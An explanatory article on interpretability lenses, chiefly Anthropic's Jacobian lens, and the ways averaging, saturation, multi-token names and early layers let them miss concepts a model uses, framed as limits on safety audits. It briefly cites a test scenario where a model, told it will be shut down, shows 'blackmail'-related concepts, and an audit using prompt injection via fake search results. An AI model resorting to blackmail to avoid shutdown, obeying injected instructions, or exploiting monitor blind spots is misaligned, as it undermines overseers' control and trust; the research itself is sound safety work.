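# How interpretability lenses can miss concepts a language model uses

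## What a lens reads and what it means to miss a concept

An interpretability lens is a fixed procedure that turns the internal state of a language model into something a person can read, usually a ranked list of words. Researchers use lenses to look for content a model works out on the way to an answer without writing it down, such as the name of an animal in a riddle or a rhyme word chosen a line ahead. Because every lens is an approximation, a model can rely on a concept that never appears in the list, and a person who has only the list cannot tell that the concept is missing.

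A recent example is the Jacobian lens from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The lens scores each word by the average effect of an internal state on what the model says now or later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used it to read unspoken steps of reasoning in Claude and proposed it as an aid for safety audits. They also wrote that it captures the structure they were looking for only approximately and incompletely. What it might miss depends on what there is to read inside a model.

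### From tokens to a vector and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, used to demonstrate the first of these lenses, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token of its input into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes that vector through 48 layers, one after another. Each layer computes an update and adds it on:

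hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector that enters layer l, and Fₗ is what the layer computes from it. Because each layer only adds to this vector, it works like a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Researchers call it the residual stream. There is one vector at each token position, and its value at a particular layer is called an activation. Each layer's attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and another part of the layer processes the information already at the current position.

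After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. The dot product of the vector and a row is that token's score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Between the model's input and output, the vector doesn't have to be readable. But *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says that in many experiments a concept behaves roughly like a direction in the space of activations, so that adding the right vector strengthens the concept and subtracting it weakens the concept. The activation's component along that direction then measures how strongly the concept is present. Models appear to represent far more concepts than an activation has dimensions. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model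 can pack many overlapping directions into one space because only a few are active at a time. GPT-2's vocabulary gives a sense of the crowding, with more than thirty tokens for every dimension of the model's vector.

When a model has more concept directions than dimensions, an activation vector can be broken down into concepts in more than one way. What a lens shows therefore depends on the choice of a dictionary of directions and a rule for which entries to list, and either choice can leave out a concept that matters.

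### The simplest lens

nostalgebraist's logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the model and treats it as if it were the last one, by applying the final normalization and the unembedding matrix directly:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this amounts to setting every later update F to zero. On GPT-2, the readouts make surprising sense and look like rough guesses that later layers refine. For example, after the fragment "aut" in "an autoregressive language model", intermediate layers favor "oreceptor" before the model converges on the correct "oregressive".

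The logit lens works on GPT-2 only because the model keeps roughly the same coordinates from layer to layer. As nostalgebraist noted, a model could rotate the vector in some arbitrary way at each layer and still perform exactly the same computation. All the information would survive, and the model would produce the same outputs, but the logit lens would return nonsense. An empty or garbled readout may therefore be due to the lens rather than the model.

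Real models drift in the same way, but more mildly. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 on an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, and that on BLOOM and OPT-125M its top token is often the input token in more than half the layers. *J-Space* compares two lenses on the same activations from Google's 34-layer Gemma model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens has "spider" among its top eight tokens only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens has "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24. This is only one prompt on one small model, but it shows how much a readout depends on the lens.

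### Encoded, shown and used

People who discuss readouts often confuse three facts that are not always true together. An activation *encodes* a concept if some procedure could recover the concept from it. A lens *shows* the concept if the concept appears in the readout under a stated criterion, such as being among the top ten tokens at some layer. The model *uses* the concept if changing the concept's representation would change what the model does.

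Encoding is the weakest of these facts, because a model's activations carry plenty of information that the model doesn't use. Researchers usually establish encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a property such as grammatical number from activations. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) says that extractability is necessary but not sufficient for use, and that the encoding a probe finds may not be the one the model uses. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's representations and measured the damage to its predictions, to test whether the model used them. They concluded, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

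Whether a lens shows a concept depends on the cut-off, which is how high the concept's token must rank to count. A token lens scores every token in the vocabulary, so a reader who went through all 50,257 entries would "find" any concept that has a token. Gurnee and colleagues set the cut-off at first place in one experiment, the top three in another and the top ten in a third. Each cut-off is reasonable for its experiment, but a detection rate measured with one does not apply to another.

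Crossing shown with used gives four cases. All the examples come from Gurnee and colleagues' experiments with Claude.

| | The model uses it | The model does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **The lens shows it** | Hit: "spider" appears while Claude works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. | False alarm: "Spanish" appears while Claude continues a Spanish passage, but replacing it with "French" leaves the continuation in Spanish. |
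| **The lens does not show it** | Miss: Claude breaks lines of text at about the right width, with no number in the readout. | Correct silence: Claude copies a sentence about a painting, with no fruit in the readout. |

In the Spanish example, Claude could hardly continue the passage without representing the language somewhere, but the experiment shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the copy of "Spanish" that the lens displays. The false alarm concerns only that copy. In the line-break example, the behavior itself is evidence that the model uses a measure of line length, because without one it could not keep breaking lines at the right column. The painting example assumes, which seems safe, that copying the sentence doesn't require thinking about fruit.

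A miss, then, is a case in which the model uses a concept and the readout does not show it. A blind spot is a kind of concept or computation that a lens misses systematically, which is worse than the same number of scattered misses because more prompts will not help. Sensitivity is the share of concepts in use that the lens shows:

sensitivity = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

If a model uses twenty concepts in a task and a lens's readout shows fourteen of them, the lens's sensitivity is 70 percent. That figure doesn't change if the readout also lists thirty words for concepts the model doesn't use. A lens can therefore list many irrelevant words and still be sensitive, or list few and still miss much of what the model uses. This makes counting the words that look relevant a poor way to judge sensitivity.

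### Why use takes an intervention to test

When Claude silently picks a sport and the word "Soccer" tops the readout just before it answers "Soccer", the match is only a correlation. What the lens reads might reflect Claude's choice without influencing it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Editing a scoreboard does not change who is winning, but when the researchers replaced the "Soccer" component of Claude's activations with an equally strong "Rugby" component, Claude reported rugby.

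That edit is a swap. In the general form, V is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for two concepts, and c holds the activation's coordinates on them. The swap exchanges the two entries of c and writes the result back:

h′ = h + V(swapped c − c)

If an activation has a coordinate of 5 on "spider" and 1 on "ant", a swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. An ablation removes the activation's component along a chosen direction. A clamp tests whether an effect travels through particular coordinates. The researcher disturbs one part of the activation while holding those coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run. If the effect of the disturbance disappears, it must have travelled through the coordinates held fixed.

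None of these tests can be interpreted on its own. Removing anything from an activation may hurt performance, so *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) requires the damage to exceed that from removing the same amount of random information, and requires performance to return close to its original level when the property is put back. Swaps have a different confound. The direction for "spider" might partly encode "8", and the one for "ant" might partly encode "6", so swapping them could insert the new answer directly and show nothing about an intermediate step. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the depths at which swaps took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which is consistent with the model identifying the animal before working out the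 number of legs.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside reviewer, repeated the multi-step fact experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with less success. Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. The reviewer suspects that the facts Qwen could manage were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris already close together in the model's space. That seems plausible, so the Qwen result does little to confirm or refute the claim about Claude.

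Failed interventions are harder to interpret than successful ones. On 50 two-step factual prompts, the swap moved the new answer to the top in 70 percent of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the other 30 percent, Claude may still have used the intermediate concept. The lens's direction for the concept may fit the model's own direction poorly, so that the swap changes only part of what the model uses. The reviewer expects this error to matter more for interventions than for reading, and notes that an ablation will typically remove only a fraction of the concept.

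### Why misses are harder to find than false alarms

A false alarm can at least be tested, because the readout names the concept. Someone who sees "Spanish" in a readout and doubts that it matters can use the lens's direction for "Spanish" to swap in another concept and see whether the output changes.

To find a concept that a lens missed, a researcher must already suspect that concept, get a direction for it from a source other than the readout, and then show that the model depends on it. In the bottom row of the table, the line-length case and the painting case look the same to someone who has only the readout, since the number is absent from one and the fruit from the other. Telling them apart required knowledge of the task. Relying on such knowledge works for line breaks, where anyone can say what a correct answer requires, but it works much less well for an open-ended decision, where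 the missed concept might be a consideration that nobody thought to look for.

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold such content in a form the lens fails to read.

### What a workspace is, and how a correct view of it can be partial

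Gurnee and colleagues set out to read a structure they call a workspace. The term comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which describes the brain as many specialized processes working in parallel, plus a small shared channel whose contents are available to all of them. In a language model, the workspace is defined by its function, as a small set of representations that the model can report, hold in mind when instructed and pass to many different later computations. For example, replacing "France" with "China" in Claude's activations changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as expected if several computations use the same representation. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, see close similarities to the human case and also discuss the limits of those similarities. This functional definition doesn't settle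 whether a model has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

The workspace is different from the lens's picture of it. The invited review reserves the term "cognitive space" for whatever the model really uses to store intermediate results, and it expects the Jacobian lens both to miss some of that content and to produce false positives. Even if every word on the lens's list were accurate, the list could still leave out concepts the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 of the lens's word directions are typically active at once in Claude's middle layers, so a reader who stops at the top ten could find ten accurate words and miss most of the active directions. Reading further down the list would reveal more of them, but it would not fix omissions caused by how the lens scores words. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical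 Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens favors directions whose effects stay consistent across contexts and token positions. A concept that the model handles differently across contexts can therefore score low even if the model depends on it heavily.

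## How the Jacobian lens is built and what its averaging loses

Gurnee and colleagues build the Jacobian lens by measuring how a small change to an activation would alter the model's later output, then averaging the results across many texts. This averaging makes the lens favor consistent effects. It accounts for much of what the lens does well, but also for several of the ways the lens can miss a concept.

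### From a small nudge to a fixed matrix

Take one text, one layer l and one token position t, and change the activation there slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the model's final vector at position t. Through attention it can also alter the final vector at every later position t′. If the change is small enough, the result is roughly proportional to it:

Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t) · Δhₗ,t

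The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives. For the GPT-2 model with 1,600 numbers per vector, it has 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns. Each entry gives how much one number in the final vector changes per unit change in one number of the activation.

A Jacobian like this describes one pair of positions in one text. To get a matrix that works for any text, Gurnee and colleagues take the average over prompts, over positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

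Jₗ = 𝔼[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

The default corpus is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles a model's training data. Each sequence contains 8,256 pairs of positions, so the average covers about 8.3 million Jacobians per layer. Only 128 of the pairs in each sequence match a position with itself. The rest measure a position's effect on later output, so the lens can pick up a word that the model might say a dozen tokens later.

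A full Jacobian takes a lot of compute. Backpropagation, the standard way to get derivatives from a network, works backwards from one output number at a time, so it needs as many backward passes as the output vector has dimensions. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which uses derivatives to measure how much each input token contributes to a prediction, needs only one backward pass because it chooses a single output direction. The same shortcut would give the Jacobian lens's direction for one word, such as "spider", with one pass per prompt. The full matrix covers the whole vocabulary, and researchers have to compute it only once per model. After that, a readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

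To read an activation, the lens puts Jₗ in the place of all the remaining layers and then applies the model's own normalization and unembedding:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged. Each row of the product W_U Jₗ is the J-lens vector of one token, a direction in the activation space of layer l. Apart from the normalization, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation.

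### Reading and swapping the spider

The full prompt in the spider example is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At intermediate layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens shows "spider" there and not "8" because it averages the Jacobian over many contexts. On this prompt, strengthening the spider component presumably makes "8" more likely too, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would link the component to both words. If, for example, one extra unit of the component raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in every context, and raises the score of "8" by 3 but only in the 1 percent of contexts that concern numbers of legs, the averages are 0.5 for "spider" and 0.03 for "8". Gurnee and colleagues say they average because a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the prompt's particular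 use of the concept, and they want only the disposition.

To swap "spider" for "ant", they use the J-lens vectors v_spider and v_ant as the two columns of the matrix V. They get the activation's coordinates c, which the swap then exchanges, from the pseudoinverse of V, written V†:

c = V†h

The swap needs a pseudoinverse because J-lens vectors overlap, and a plain dot product would count the shared part twice. When neither vector is a multiple of the other, the pseudoinverse V† equals (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

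An example with made-up numbers shows the difference. Let v_spider be (1, 0, 0) and v_ant be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let the activation be (5.6, 0.8, 2). The dot products are 5.6 for "spider" and 4.0 for "ant", so "ant" would rank fairly high in a readout. The pseudoinverse gives coordinates of 5 and 1. Most of the score for "ant" comes from its overlap with "spider", which is one reason readouts tend to contain clusters of related words. Swapping the coordinates to 1 and 5 changes the activation to (4, 4, 2). The third number stays the same because both vectors are zero there.

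Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude's output from "8" to "6" by making this swap at every token position in the prompt. J-lens vectors worked better for such edits than directions from other lenses. On two-step prompts, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction for the same word.

The vectors still don't exactly match whatever the model uses. In a set of 192 swaps among countries, months, animals and number words, 76 put the expected new answer in first place. Doubling the size of the edit raised that to 101. In many of the failures at normal strength, the new answer moved up the ranking without reaching the top. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the edit pushed the activation in the right direction but not far enough.

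### Effects that cancel or fade in the average

The averaging that keeps "8" out of the spider readout can also remove concepts that matter. The extreme case is an effect that changes sign. Suppose that some component of the activation raises the score of "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is

½ · (+2) + ½ · (−2) = 0

and the component contributes nothing to the readout for "yes", although it changes the answer every time. These numbers are an illustration, but the mechanism is an ordinary one. It arises whenever a concept a acts by multiplying something else, b, as in the product a · b. The derivative with respect to a is then b, and if b is positive as often as it is negative, the average vanishes. A marker that a question contains a negation might behave like this, since it favors "yes" or "no" depending on what the question says.

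More data cannot recover an effect that averages to zero, because a larger corpus only brings the estimate closer to the true average. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens beats the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10 prompts, and that increasing the number to 1,000 brings only modest gains. These results show that the estimate settles quickly, but they don't measure how much the average leaves out.

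Complete cancellation is probably rare, and averaging is more likely to weaken an effect. If a component raises a word's score by 2 in one context out of twenty and does nothing in the rest, its average effect is 0.1. A component that raises another word's score by 0.3 in every context gets three times the weight. The lens uses these averages even in the one context where the first component matters, so that component's word may rank below dozens of others.

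The average also runs over later positions, so effects can cancel over time. A model that is about to write "spider" becomes more likely to use the word now, but may become less likely to use it in the next clause, where "it" is enough. The length of the sequences in the corpus also limits how far ahead the lens can measure. In a sequence of 128 tokens, no effect can appear more than 127 tokens after its source. If a concept affected the wording of a long document only hundreds of tokens later, the average would miss that effect entirely.

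This last limit seems less serious in practice. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to role-play transcripts of roughly one to eight thousand tokens, in which Claude drifted from its usual character. The lens often ranked "disclaimer" and "fictional" highly at the start of Claude's turns. The vectors evidently carry over to much longer texts, at least for concepts that also affect wording at short range.

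### Thresholds and saturation

A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, so in a network it can be zero even where a larger change would have a large effect. Suppose a unit inside the model outputs max(0, x − 1), which is zero until its input x exceeds 1. At x = 0.4, its derivative is zero. Raising x by 0.1 leaves the output at zero, but raising it by 1 brings the output to 0.4. If a concept affects the answer only through this unit, a Jacobian taken at x = 0.4 shows no effect.

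Two facts make the problem less severe. Many current models use smooth units, whose derivative below the threshold is small but not exactly zero. The average also includes other contexts, and the unit is already active in some of them. If the unit in the example were above its threshold in 5 percent of contexts, with a derivative of 1 there, the average would be 0.05. The concept would then get a low score, which may not be enough to reach the top of a list.

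Derivatives can also understate a concept's effect on attention. An attention head, one of the parallel units that copy information between positions, divides its weight among the earlier tokens. With two candidate tokens, the derivative of one token's weight p with respect to its score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the weight is evenly split and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If a concept has already led a head to put nearly all its weight on one token, the concept's measured effect on that weight is therefore small, even if removing the concept would shift the weight to the other token.

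The readout formula adds a further approximation, because the Jacobian describes the effects of small changes but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation. The approximation may not hold at that scale. Through most of the network, the resulting readout is further from the model's actual next-token distribution than even the uncorrected logit lens's readout. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they think a readout of intermediate steps shouldn't look like a prediction of the output. That is reasonable, but it also means that nobody can check the lens by comparing its readouts with the model's output.

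### How much the design choices matter

Several details of the construction could have gone differently, and Gurnee and colleagues tried the main alternatives on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The formula refers to the final layer, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier. Including the final layer sometimes made the readouts noisier, perhaps because that layer specializes in adjusting next-token probabilities and contains less meaning.

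Another variant holds the attention pattern fixed while computing derivatives, so it counts what a head copies but ignores any influence on where the head attends. Removing the resulting vectors from the activation sometimes had a larger causal effect. However, this variant cannot detect a concept that works only by redirecting attention.

A few prompts have very large Jacobians, and taking the median over prompts instead of the mean limits their influence. For example, if 999 prompts showed an effect of 0.1 and one showed 200, the mean would be about 0.3, with two thirds of it coming from a single text, while the median would be 0.1. But the median doesn't help when an effect's positive and negative values cancel across prompts, and it is exactly zero for an effect present in only one context out of twenty. In the tests, the two versions performed about equally well, though the mean was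 slightly better at finding intermediate concepts.

Gurnee and colleagues also separated effects on the present token from effects on later tokens. On the benchmarks, versions of the lens restricted to the present token outperform the logit lens only slightly, so most of the measured advantage comes from including later tokens. According to the invited review, they nonetheless find that even the restricted version's readouts look better on inspection in the earlier part of the range of layers where the lens works. The benchmark would not capture this improvement, because a concept that appears early usually remains in later layers, where the logit lens can read it too.

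Selecting different text or excluding some token positions did not meaningfully improve the lens. The agreement among all these versions suggests that such details matter little. It is less informative about what the lens misses, because every version averages a first-order derivative, and the tests looked only for intermediate concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance and that have single-word names.

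### An exact Jacobian for a single input

Computing a separate Jacobian for each input would avoid any information loss from averaging. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that such a matrix can be almost exact if the nonlinear parts of the computation are treated as constants. Golden fixes the scale factor in each normalization step, the gate in each unit and the attention weights in each head at the values they take on a particular input. This leaves a linear map, which he calls the detached Jacobian. Applying it to that input reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error of about one part in a million at standard numerical precision. The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the vector this accurately on the same input.

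A single unit with the Swish function, x · sigmoid(x), which several open models use, shows why. At x = 2 the sigmoid is about 0.88, so the output is about 1.76. Fixing the sigmoid at 0.88 gives a straight line with slope 0.88, which has the same output at x = 2. Multiplying x by the true derivative there, about 1.09, would give 2.18 instead. But the line is wrong at most other inputs. At x = −2, for example, it gives −1.76, while the real output is about −0.24.

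The detached Jacobian has the same limitation on a larger scale. Golden notes that it becomes extremely different a short distance from the input, and that researchers must recompute it for every new text. So it gives them no fixed direction for "spider" to look for in a second prompt. A separate matrix for each input would preserve effects of +2 in one context and −2 in another, which cancel out in the average. But each matrix would also mix the concept with how it is used in that prompt, as with "spider" and "8".

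A method that is exact on one input can still miss some of the causes of the model's output. If it treats a gate as a constant, it leaves out the effect of any concept that acts by opening that gate. For example, Llama 3.1 8B continues the fragment "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "Golden", and Golden's method brings out words such as "bridge", "Oakland" and "highway" in the middle layers. Those words describe how the model transforms this input, but they don't establish which concepts would change the prediction if they were different.

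### Why a fitted lens jumps to the answer

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues looks similar to the Jacobian lens on paper. It also has one matrix per layer, with a constant vector added:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

For the tuned lens, researchers instead obtain the matrix by training Aₗ and bₗ to make the readout match the model's final output as closely as possible. As a result, the tuned lens is the best of the three at predicting the next token from any layer, but poor at showing the model's intermediate steps.

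Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a question that Claude answers using the planet Mars as an intermediate step. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 percent of the way through the model onwards. In some layers "Mars" appears further down its list, below predictions of the output. When the next token is a line break, as between two lines of a poem, the tuned lens shows whitespace. Across their test sets, the tuned lens found known intermediate concepts less often than either of the other lenses.

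The invited reviewer attributes this to the difference between a regression and a derivative. A regression predicts the final layer using everything that usually accompanies a concept. If Claude's activation contains "basketball", the prediction includes whatever Claude tends to work out next in texts about basketball. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny increase in the concept alone. The increase is too small to switch on further processing, so the derivative shows what the activation contains without the associations that later layers would add.

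Suppose a model goes on to output "8" in 60 percent of the cases where "spider" is present in an activation, and never otherwise, but gets the "8" from a different token position. A regression would give "spider" a weight of 0.6 on "8", while the derivative would be zero, because changing the spider component at this position would not affect the number.

The explanation seems right for correlations of that kind but incomplete for the spider prompt. There the number depends on the animal, and if the units that compute the number from the animal are already active, even a tiny increase in "spider" will pass through them and raise "8". A derivative from that prompt alone would include the answer. Averaging over other texts removes it, because few of them involve counting legs. The lens's success with only 10 prompts fits this account, since 10 unrelated texts are unlikely to use a concept in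 the same way.

The way the tuned lens is fitted must account for at least part of its weaker performance. The tuned lens targets only the next token, while the Jacobian lens includes later ones, but this difference can't explain the whole gap. A version of the Jacobian lens that covers only the present token still does slightly better than the logit lens, which does better than the tuned lens.

### The early layers

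All the losses so far get worse with distance from the output, because an activation's effects can become more dependent on context at each layer they pass through. As a rough illustration, if 95 percent of a concept's average effect survived each layer, about 60 percent would remain after 10 layers and less than 5 percent after 60.

The J-lens readouts fail in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues place the start of the useful range about 38% of the way through the model. Before that point, the scores look close to random, no small group of words stands out, and the top word hardly ever matches the model's next token. The J-lens vectors there also lie in a small part of the activation space, so vectors for different words can't differ much.

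All of these measurements come from the lens, so they cannot show whether the early layers lack the content or hold it in a form the lens can't read. Golden's method doesn't settle the question either. He left the early layers out of his results because the words he obtained there were unintelligible. But he decoded intermediate layers with the vocabulary of the model's input and output, so the words could have been unintelligible because the early layers use a different format.

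Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a change in the model that they could measure without the lens. They took ordinary sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended each with a country that was partly one country and partly another. To make the mixture, they blended the input vectors of two country names, e_A and e_B:

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and raised α in steps from 0 (purely country B) to 1 (purely country A). At each layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line between the activations for the two pure cases, with 0.5 meaning halfway.

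In the early layers, the activation followed the mixture smoothly, so a blend with 30 percent of country A lay roughly 30 percent of the way along the line. From about layer 38, it stayed near one end or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. For the most ambiguous blends, the early activations clustered around 0.5. In the middle and late layers, the activations for individual sentences fell mostly on one side or the other, so the model was not simply preserving the mixture.

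This is good evidence that something in the model changes near the depth where the readouts become meaningful, and that the boundary isn't purely a product of the lens. But the boundary is too gradual to pin to a single number. One measure of its sharpness is how much α must rise to move the activation from 10 to 90 percent of the way along the line. A perfectly proportional response would need a rise of 0.8. The required rise drops steeply between about layer 21 and layer 42, so much of the change happens before the range in which Gurnee and colleagues trust the lens.

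The early layers still carry information about the countries. An activation that lies 30 percent of the way from one country to another contains information about both. Even when the input is simply one country's name, with no blending, the lens ranks neither country highly in the very first layers. The information must be in the activation, since the model has just received the name. The model also uses it, because changing the blend at the input changes which country the later layers represent. At those first layers, then, the lens misses a concept that the model depends on, and it begins to show the name only a few layers later.

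A lens for a workspace may have no reason to display the identity of an input word, such as a country name, because the word is only the starting point for the model's computation. This defense of the lens is harder to make for a concept that the model works out in its early layers from several words together. The experiment did not test such a concept, because each country entered the model as a single token.

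## Concepts that have no single-token name

Every country in the blending experiment had a single-token name, and so did every intermediate concept in the tests that compared the Jacobian lens with other lenses. The lens has one vector per token, so a concept without its own token cannot appear in the readout at any cut-off. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists this first among the lens's limitations.

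### What the tokenizer can name

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training, mostly according to how often strings of letters occur in text. Common words usually get one token and rarer words get several. For Claude, "spider" is a single token, but "blackmail" starts with the token "black" and "photosynthesis" with "phot". These boundaries have little to do with which concepts are useful to the model. The invited reviewer notes that many models split numbers into separate digits, and thinks such a model probably still has a single direction for twenty-two.

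A vector for the whole word is hard to compute because a model writes one token at a time. The probability of writing "blackmail" is a product:

P(black, mail) = P(black) · P(mail | black)

At any one position, the model computes only the first factor. Computing the second requires adding "black" to the text and running the model further. In the corpus used to build the lens, "black" is rarely followed by "mail", so the averages contain almost no information about the pair.

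Combining the vectors of the fragments doesn't work well either. A sum of token vectors is the same for "black hole" and "hole black", as Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. They also tested how well fragments stand in for a word, using 500 words that are single tokens in five open models, so that each word had its own J-lens vector as a reference. They split each word in two, as in "air" and "port". The first fragment's vector picked out the right word from the 500 in 29 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the mean of the two fragments' vectors did so in 23 to 67 percent. Chance would be 0.2 percent, so the fragments carry information about the word, but they often lead to the wrong one.

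When a lens shows only part of a concept's name, whether a reader can identify the concept depends on the other tokens in the list. In one safety test, Claude reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The readout includes "black", "leverage", "compromise" and "scandal", and a reader who sees all four can guess that the concept is blackmail. Gong and colleagues give a harder case, in which Llama 3.1 8B is given a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the lens ranks "black" eighth. A reader who has seen the prompt will think of a black hole, but the readout alone would fit black coffee equally well.

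Prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model reads, has no single-token name. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing agent gave the model invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The readout listed "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries, among words such as "fake", "fraud" and "poison". In this case, the two words were enough for someone who knows the term to recognize the concept. The invited reviewer had not thought of prompt injection on first reading the case, and was impressed that the lens could suggest it.

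Abstract concepts may not even leave recognizable halves. Suppose the model represents a concept with one clean direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each of sixty words and no higher with any other word. When the concept is active, the scores of all sixty words rise a little. If ten other words score higher because of something else in the activation, none of the sixty will appear in the top ten. Gurnee and colleagues expect some abstract concepts to spread out like this, but nobody has counted them.

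Gurnee and colleagues also report that they could not interpret the top tokens at all in readouts from some positions and layers. The cause might be noise from the averaging, a concept with no single-token name, or content they failed to recognize. They have not measured how often such readouts occur. A reader who sees an unreadable list can at least tell that something may be missing, whereas a list of sensible words looks complete even when it leaves out a multi-token concept.

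### Longer names, fewer hits

To measure the effect of name length, Gurnee and colleagues assembled 126 multi-step prompts whose intermediate concepts had names of one to four tokens. They counted how often the concept reached the top ten of the readout. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token concepts, but its success fell sharply as names grew longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help.

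Swaps showed the same decline. The researchers tried 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single-token names and 59 with longer ones, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match the swap. For the pair Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, the prompt identifies Tchaikovsky only through two of his ballets and asks for the composer's nationality. The model answers "Russian". Exchanging the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two names, does not change the answer to "German".

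With only 59 pairs, a success rate near 50 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 points either way, and the groups for each length are even smaller. The test is good evidence of a steep decline, but not of the exact difference between three tokens and four.

The decline seems to come mainly from the token vectors. Concepts with long names also tend to be rarer, and the model might represent them more weakly, but then other lenses should do worse on them too. The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues ran on the same prompts, had roughly the same success rate at every name length.

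### The template lens

The template lens gives longer words vectors of their own. Gurnee and colleagues begin with a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it and stop just before it would appear. The passages vary in topic and style and never contain the word. The researchers then run the model on them and average the activations at the last position, which gives a mean activation μ_w for the word w. The word's template is

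t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ is the mean over the passages for all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.

Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, a step called whitening, shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot across passages. Suppose the passages for one word shift the first number of the activation by 5 and the second by 1, and that the two numbers are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. Whitening turns (5, 1) into (0.05, 1). The first number shrinks because it typically varies by 10 from passage to passage, so a shift of 5 is weak evidence about the word.

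It isn't obvious that averages of this kind should have anything to do with a Jacobian. The link is Stein's lemma, which holds for a Gaussian variable x with mean μ and covariance Σ and a differentiable function g:

𝔼[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ 𝔼[g(x)(x − μ)]

Let x be the activation and g(x) the probability that the model writes w next. The left side is the average effect of a small change in the activation on that probability, which is close to what the Jacobian lens measures for a single token. On the right side, weighting each activation by the probability of w gives P(w)(μ_w − μ), so the right side equals the template apart from the constant factor P(w) and the small λ. Computing the template requires no derivative, so it works for words of any length.

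Real activations are not Gaussian, and the next word also depends on activations at earlier positions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar argument to connect the Jacobian lens with the best linear readout, and works out the errors caused by non-Gaussian activations and nonlinearity.

The two sides of the formula can differ widely, as an example with one number shows. Suppose x is −1 or +1, equally often, and the model writes w whenever x is +1. If the probability of w is flat around both values and rises only between them, its derivative is zero in every context that occurs, but the right side of the formula is one half. This somewhat resembles Claude's middle layers, where the activations for blended countries mostly settled near one country or the other. In such a case, the template lens would find a concept that the Jacobian lens misses because of saturation. However,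 the right side would also be one half if x merely occurred together with w without influencing it.

Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer in early layers and misses the intermediate concept. This happens because a template records everything that tends to be present when the model is about to say a word, including the clues that lead to that word.

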